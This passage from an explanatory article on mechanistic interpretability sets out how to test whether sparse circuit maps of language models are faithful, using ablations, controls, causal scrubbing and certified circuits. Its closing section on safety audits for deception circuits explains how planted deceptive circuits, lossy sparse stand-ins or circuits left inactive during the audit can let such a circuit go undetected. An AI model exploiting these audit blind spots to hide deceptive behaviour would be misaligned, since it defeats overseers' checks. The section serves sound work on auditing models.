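| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.583 | 0.00003 |

This is strong evidence that the models rely on the top 20 connections and that these connections, unlike the Name Mover Heads, have no compact backup that takes over when they are removed. The circuits were also stable, overlapping by 80–100% between searches on different samples.

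Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that a backup could still exist if it were spread over many connections or served a different kind of prompt. The top 20 connections may also be a bottleneck. The connection from the input to the first MLP was among the highest-ranked, and later parts may get much of their information about the verb from that MLP. Cutting this connection could then disable the later routes together, however many there are. It is also one of the three connections in Chen and colleagues' core, although cutting it alone did no harm on the Mary-and-John task.

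The circuits also didn't account for everything the models can do with animacy. When Punzo and colleagues changed both the sentences and the possible endings, GPT-2 was 86% accurate, but its circuit was 5% accurate. The other three circuits scored 17–52%, while their full models scored 84–94%. The models must therefore use connections outside these circuits for the changed versions of the task.

### Which claims survive

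Different circuits, each with its own map, can be enough on their own to produce the same answer, so showing that one is sufficient doesn't justify calling it *the* mechanism.

The reliance claim also holds if removing the kept links from the full model damages the behaviour, as in Punzo and colleagues' experiment. If removing them does no damage, the result is ambiguous, as with Twins and Backup. In the two-head example, removing A lowers the right answer's score from 6 to 3, which shows that A contributes even though the answer stays the same. If other parts compensate, the score may hardly change either.

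Having more than one sparse map weakens the exclusion claim most. Suppose two maps of the same prompt have no links in common. If the full model uses only the links in the first map, the second map's reliance claim is false. If it uses links from both, both exclusion claims are false. At most one of the maps can therefore be right about both what the full model uses and what it ignores. Failing to find a backup doesn't establish exclusion either, because the full model could use a dropped link that can't produce the output alone.

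The same-role claim can hold even if there are several maps. In the two-head example, A does the same job with or without B, though it supplies only half the score when both are present. Self-repair threatens the claim more, because removing one part can change what another contributes. A part that lowers the right answer's score in the full model can raise it in the pruned one, even though its weights are the same.

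## What tests should a sparse map pass before it is trusted?

The four claims concern different models, so no single experiment can test them all. Sufficiency is about the pruned model, reliance and exclusion are about the full model, and the same-role claim compares the two.

### Sufficiency: compare whole distributions

A good test compares the sparse and full models' probabilities for all possible next tokens. Checking only the most likely token is too lenient, because a map can keep the answer and still lose whatever made the full model unsure of it. If the answer has several tokens, the analyst can feed both models the full model's answer and compare their probabilities at each step.

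The test prompts should be new and vary in ways that could expose a false rule, as the same-gender prompts did for the pronoun circuits. An analyst can also test a mask made for one prompt by keeping the mask fixed and changing a detail of the prompt without moving any tokens, such as replacing one four-digit number with another. If the mask shows how the model retrieves the number, it should work for the new number too.

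This test needs only one run of each model per prompt, and it catches missing parts that affect the output. An analyst who looks only at the average divergence can miss a large failure. If the divergence is 0 on 99 prompts and 5 on the last one, the average is only 0.05. A pruned model can also pass the test while using a different mechanism from the full model.

### Reliance: cut the kept links in the full model

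To test whether the full model relies on the kept links, the analyst disturbs them in that model and measures how its output scores change. The best method is to leave the attention weights alone and replace the value carried by each link with the value from a prompt that has a different answer, because deleting the link and rescaling the other weights would change the contribution of every other link in the head.

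This test catches maps made of parts that the full model doesn't use, and it takes about one run per set of links. Self-repair can make a part look less important than it is. A part can also look essential when it isn't, as a toy network in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows. The network takes two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs $x_2$. It combines six components with exclusive or, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are equal. One component carries $x_2$, one is always 0, two carry $x_1$, and two carry the exclusive or of $x_1$ and $x_2$. The matching pairs cancel out, leaving $x_2$.

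Removing either of the two $x_1$ components makes the output wrong, but removing both changes nothing. An analyst who removes components one at a time would conclude that the network needs both. It's therefore worth cutting the kept links in groups as well as one at a time.

### Exclusion: disturb the dropped links in many combinations

One test is to disturb the dropped links in the full model while leaving the kept links in place. Disturbing all the dropped links at once can miss those whose effects cancel, and disturbing them one at a time can miss those that carry copies of the same signal.

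Disturbing a random half of the dropped links at a time can reveal both links that cancel each other and links that carry copies of the same signal. If two dropped links cancel, half of all random draws disturb exactly one of them and reveal the effect. The chance that ten draws all miss it is 1 in 1,024. If five links carry copies of a signal and any one copy is enough, only 1 draw in 32 disturbs all five, so 100 draws would miss the signal about 4% of the time.

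The test needs many runs of the full model, and a correct map can still fail it. Disturbing half of a model's links can damage its output in ways that have little to do with the task. Using replacement values from similar prompts reduces this risk, but it leaves anything the prompts have in common unchanged.

### Same role: intervene in both models

To test whether a kept part plays the same role in the sparse and full models, the analyst first runs both models on the same prompts and compares the vector that the part writes to the residual stream in each. The analyst compares the vectors' lengths as well as their directions, because a head can write the same information at a tenth of the strength. The analyst then makes the same change to that part in each model and compares the effects on the output.

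The activation comparison detects parts that change meaning after pruning, like the "question detector" in the replication of Gao and colleagues' work. The intervention detects parts whose activations match but whose effects differ, which can happen if pruning removed the later parts that use their output.

With a mask or a circuit, this test takes little more work than the others. Retrained models are harder to compare because they may represent the same information along different directions. The analyst then needs something like the bridges that Gao and colleagues trained, and a mismatch may come from the bridge itself.

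### Controls

Each result also needs a comparison that shows how well a bad map would do.

| Control | What it catches | Cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random masks of the same size | A map that works only because it keeps so many links | A few dozen runs | They are too easy to beat if they drop the attention sinks |
| A nonsense task | A search that can build a circuit for almost anything | One more search | The nonsense task may be harder to fit for unrelated reasons |
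| The same search on a model with random weights | Structure that comes from the search or the architecture | One more search per model | A model that can't do the task is a weak rival |
| Several random seeds and samples of prompts | Parts that the search kept by accident | One search each | Every search may share the same bias |
| Several kinds of ablation | Results that depend on the replacement values | One evaluation each | They may all put the model in an abnormal state |

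CircuitKIT, a software library for finding and testing circuits, includes several of these controls. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) used it in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* to find circuits that kept about 70% of each model's heads and MLPs. On the Mary-and-John task, the circuit in Gemma-2-2B had a perfect patching score of 1.00, but it produced a logit difference only 1.2 times that of a random circuit of the same size. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with zeros, its score fell to 0.24.

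Stability scores need a baseline too. Circuits from different samples of prompts overlapped by 0.80–0.92 (shared parts divided by all the parts in either circuit), but two random selections of 70% of the parts would already overlap by about 0.49 / 0.91 = 0.54.

### When a faithfulness score ranks the worse circuit higher

Researchers often choose among circuits by a faithfulness score, which measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's output when everything outside it is replaced with other values. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the better circuit gets the higher score.

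They compared pairs of circuits with equal numbers of parts. Their main score was the KL divergence between a circuit's output probabilities and the full model's on 100 prompts. They checked scores against how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts. For the year task, they instead checked against how often the circuit gave a later year than the starting one. They count a pair as misranked if the score favours the circuit that does worse on this check.

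Four search methods found the circuits on four language-model tasks. EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's importance from gradients, ACDC removes connections one by one, and Edge-SP trains a mask. The table shows the share of pairs that the score misranked when the replacement values came from other prompts (resampling), from averages or from zeros.

| Search method | Resampling | Mean | Zero | Average loss on the yardstick, resampling |
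|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

The resampling results are less serious than they look, because an average loss of one or two points is one or two prompts out of 100, which means many of these pairs were nearly tied. The yardstick also uses resampling, so the two measures differ mainly in what they count. A small change in probabilities can flip a close answer, while a larger change elsewhere may leave the answer the same. These cases are a reason to report both the divergence and the agreement in answers, but they don't show which circuit is closer to the model's mechanism.

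The results for zero ablation are more serious. Geng and colleagues also made new circuits by swapping parts in and out of known ones. On the year task, zero ablation misranked 53% of pairs of these circuits, and the circuit it ranked higher did 26 points worse on average. In one small model built around a known mechanism, it scored the altered circuit above the correct one in 72% of comparisons, although those altered circuits matched the model's answers 61 points less often.

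Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to "context distortion," meaning that replacing the dropped signals also changes the inputs to the parts that remain. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the full model's signals outside the circuits. The score then ranked 96 of the pairs correctly, on new prompts as well. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough.

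This is good evidence that the replaced context contributes to the errors. But the search tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair, and it would help to know how often the same procedure reverses a correct ranking. The restored signals may also supply information that the circuit couldn't compute itself, so the researchers don't recommend restoration as a new score.

A high faithfulness score may also be weak evidence that a circuit is useful. Seth and colleagues compared ten ways of ranking the parts of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. For each ranking, they measured the patching faithfulness of the resulting circuit, then removed the lowest-ranked 30% of the model and measured how much accuracy remained. Rankings that produced more faithful circuits tended to retain less accuracy after pruning (Spearman rank correlation −0.78). One ranking retained 98.6% of the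 original accuracy, while EAP-IG's retained 57.1%, close to the 51.9% for random pruning.

This result comes from one model, one task and one seed, and the sign of the correlation changed across tasks in the team's wider tests. It also doesn't show that the faithful circuits were wrong. A ranking can identify the parts that matter most for a task but be unreliable about the parts that matter least, which pruning depends on. When the team reduced the numerical precision of less important parts instead of removing them, patching faithfulness didn't predict the result (correlation 0.23, not significant), but faithfulness under zero ablation did (0.73, across nine rankings). So it makes sense to test a map with an intervention similar to the one it will guide.

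### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

The tests for reliance and exclusion show only which parts matter. Two stricter methods test whether the analyst has correctly described what those parts do.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced causal scrubbing in 2022. The analyst states what each part's output depends on, then replaces that output with one from another prompt that should be equivalent. For example, if a head supposedly carries only a four-digit code, its output should be interchangeable with its output on any other prompt with the same code, whatever the surrounding text. Parts that the explanation calls irrelevant receive values from unrelated prompts. If the explanation is right, the model should perform about as well as before:

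$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

Here *L* is the prediction loss, measured with unrelated values everywhere, after scrubbing, and in the full model. If these three losses are 4.5, 0.9 and 0.5, the explanation recovers (4.5 − 0.9) / (4.5 − 0.5) = 90% of the performance.

Ordinary ablation leaves the kept parts running normally. Causal scrubbing also replaces their values with values from other prompts that the explanation treats as equivalent, so it can reveal that a head carries information the explanation omits, such as the position of the code. It takes more computation because each part may need values from several other prompts, and the parts that feed into it may need their own replacements. A vague explanation can also pass too easily. If an analyst claims that a head's output depends on the whole prompt, no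 other prompt counts as equivalent, so the head's output never changes.

Causal abstraction compares the model with an algorithm that the analyst writes down. Suppose the algorithm adds three numbers by first computing the sum of the first two, and the analyst thinks that a certain vector in the model stores this sum. The test goes like this:

1. Run the model on 6 + 1 + 9 and save the vector, which should represent 7.
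2. Run the model on 2 + 3 + 4 and replace the vector with the saved one.
3. Check whether the model answers 7 + 4 = 11, as the algorithm predicts.

The score is the share of such swaps in which the model gives the predicted answer. This test is more demanding than checking that an ablation does damage, because the model must make a specific error. But the answer would still be 11 if the vector stored 6 and 1 separately and a later layer added them. Both methods judge an explanation by the effects it predicts on the output, so they can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same effects.

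Analysts often search for the vector that best fits their proposed algorithm, and a flexible search may find one even if the model doesn't use that algorithm. The random-weights control is most useful here. Geng and colleagues also cite earlier work in which interventions changed a model's output through a normally dormant pathway.

### Letting an adversary choose what to disturb

An adversarial test uses an optimiser to find the most damaging set of dropped links, because random draws are unlikely to find a rare combination that matters. Wang and colleagues' circuit, for example, passed with random removals but failed when they searched for damaging ones.

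Without limits on the adversary, this test would reject almost any map. For example, a late head might do nothing on the current prompt but copy a name on others. If the adversary feeds it values from a prompt where it copies "John", its output may override the right answer. That shows the head can influence the output, but not that the full model used it on the current prompt.

The adversary should therefore use only values that the links take on similar prompts, and disturb only a limited number of links at a time. It should find a damaging set of links on one group of prompts and confirm it on another. Running the same search against random maps shows how much damage it can do to any map. A failed search doesn't prove that no damaging set exists, even within these limits.

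Testers can also choose prompts to try to make the map fail. Geng and colleagues cite *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), which found inputs on which published circuits behave differently from the full model.

### Circuits with provable guarantees

Hadad and colleagues prove that no bad case exists within a defined region of inputs, instead of searching for one. They use a verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's output for every input in a region. To compare a circuit with the full network, they join the two into one larger network and use the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs.

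They prove two kinds of robustness. Input robustness means that the circuit stays close to the full network for every small change to the pixels of an image. Patching robustness is closer to an exclusion test. Let *C* be the circuit, *G* the full network and $\mathcal H$ the set of values that the dropped parts can take when the network processes any input in a chosen region. For an image *x*, the guarantee is

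$$|f_C(x \mid \text{dropped parts} = \alpha) - f_G(x)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \alpha \in \mathcal H$$

In the image-classification tests, *f* is the score of the correct class only. The table gives average results for patching robustness, including the share of circuits found with mean ablation that also met the guarantee.

| Images | Parts in the network | Parts in the certified circuit | Time per circuit | Mean-ablation circuits that passed |
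|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport runways | 8 | 5.4 | 3 minutes | 63.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 17.0 | 12 minutes | 55.7% |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 34.3 | 48 minutes | 40.5% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 65.6 | 90 minutes | 33.3% |

Many circuits therefore looked faithful when the dropped parts were set to their average values, but failed for other values those parts could take. The certified circuits weren't much larger, but they kept between 55% and 91% of each network, so they weren't sparse.

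The guarantees are also narrow. Each circuit covers a batch of three images, and the tolerance can be large. In the pixel tests on digits, the score could differ by 2, enough to change the odds of the correct class by a factor of up to 7.4 if the other scores stay the same. None of these networks is a language model, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle the most advanced models. For a language model with thousands of heads and neurons, random and adversarial tests are the practical option.

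### Do strict tests reject useful explanations?

A map can fail a strict test even if researchers have learned something true from it. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit leaves out an attention layer that amplifies the signal in the full model, yet it led to the correct prediction that the model would fail on long lists. Scientists in other fields also use models that leave things out. If a map had to match every probability on every prompt, it might have to include most of the network, as the certified CIFAR-10 circuits do.

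A good map may also fail because the test is flawed. For example, replacing the dropped signals can disrupt the parts that remain.

For these reasons, analysts should make narrower claims, but they should still run the tests. A reliance test can confirm a partial explanation, such as "This head supplies about 40% of the preference for the right answer on prompts of this kind." The analyst can then report how much of the behaviour remains unexplained. Published circuits differ greatly in how much they leave unexplained. In Geng and colleagues' tests, Wang and colleagues' circuit gave the same answer as the full model 99% of the time, while a circuit for completing descriptions of Python functions did so 34% of the time.

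How strict the tests should be depends on what the map is for. A rough map can be enough to suggest the next experiment, and a mistake in it does little harm if that experiment would expose it. Concluding that a model has no other way to produce a behaviour requires much stronger evidence.

### Testing one head on a 10,000-token prompt

Suppose an analyst claims that head 3 in layer 14 carries a hidden fact, the needle, to the answer. The sentence "The code for Lisbon is 4821" appears in the middle of a 10,000-token prompt, which ends by asking for that code. The analyst also prepares a second prompt, identical except that the code is 7093.

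| Claim | Experiment | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Keep only the map's links, then repeat with 100 other codes and the same mask | The probabilities match the full model's for the whole answer | Only the first digits match, or only the original code works |
| Reliance | In the full model, replace the values that the head reads from the needle with those from the second prompt | The answer shifts towards 7093 | The answer stays at 4821 |
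| Exclusion | Leave this head alone and replace random halves of the dropped links' values with those from the second prompt | The answer stays at 4821 with nearly the same probability | The answer shifts towards 7093 |
| Same role | Compare the head's output in the full and pruned runs | The vectors have similar directions and lengths | The head reads the needle only after pruning |

Swapping the code is more informative than setting the head's output to zero. If the head only passes the needle's location to a later head, zeroing its output would still break the answer, but the swap would leave the answer at 4821 because the needle is in the same place in both prompts. A swap with no effect could also mean that another head compensated. The analyst can check for this by measuring how much the head adds to the score for 4821 in an undisturbed run.

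A result may also fall between pass and fail. Suppose the full model's score for 4821 is 8 points higher than its score for 7093 on the original prompt and 8 points lower on the second. If swapping the head's values reduces 4821's lead from 8 points to 2, the head accounts for 6 points of the 16-point difference between the prompts, or 37.5%. The reliance claim holds, but other parts must carry much of the information. To find them, the exclusion test has to cover more than the links that end at the needle, because an earlier head may already have copied the code to another token.

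Two controls would make the result more convincing. The first is to swap the values of another head that attends to the needle just as strongly, which would show whether the effect is specific to the original head. The second is to change a code for a different city elsewhere in the prompt, which should not affect the answer.

The reliance test takes little compute even at this length. It changes only what the final tokens attend to, so the analyst can process the prompt once, store the keys and values, and rerun only the answer. The exclusion test also changes earlier tokens, so 100 random draws require 100 full runs.

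### Safety audits and the proxy fidelity problem

Auditors may want to know whether a model contains a circuit for deceiving its users. If they report that no such circuit was found, they are making a much broader exclusion claim than the claim about the needle, because it covers every part of the model and every situation in which the circuit might become active.

When a search finds no circuit for deception, the value of that result depends on how likely the search was to find one if it existed. Auditors can estimate this by training copies of the model to deceive in known ways and counting how many of the resulting circuits the search finds. Even if it finds all 20 planted circuits, it could miss up to 14% of such circuits (at 95% confidence). Planted circuits may also be easier to find than one that developed in ordinary training.

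If the auditors search a sparse stand-in, the circuit must also have survived the conversion from the original model. Barez and colleagues list this proxy fidelity problem among the field's open problems. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the original model has the circuit. Let *r* be the chance that the stand-in keeps it, and *d* the chance that the search finds it there. If the search never raises false alarms, the probability that the original has the circuit after a search finds nothing is

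$$\frac{0.1\,(1 - rd)}{0.1\,(1 - rd) + 0.9}$$

With *d* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.8, the probability falls from 10% to 2.6%. With *r* = 0.3, it falls only to 7.4%, even though the search is just as good. The auditors would need to measure *r* too, for example by planting circuits in the original model and checking whether they are still present in the stand-in.

Searching the original model directly avoids this problem, but the search can still miss a circuit that is inactive on every prompt in the audit. Disturbing that circuit's links would change nothing on those prompts, so a map that leaves it out would pass the exclusion test.
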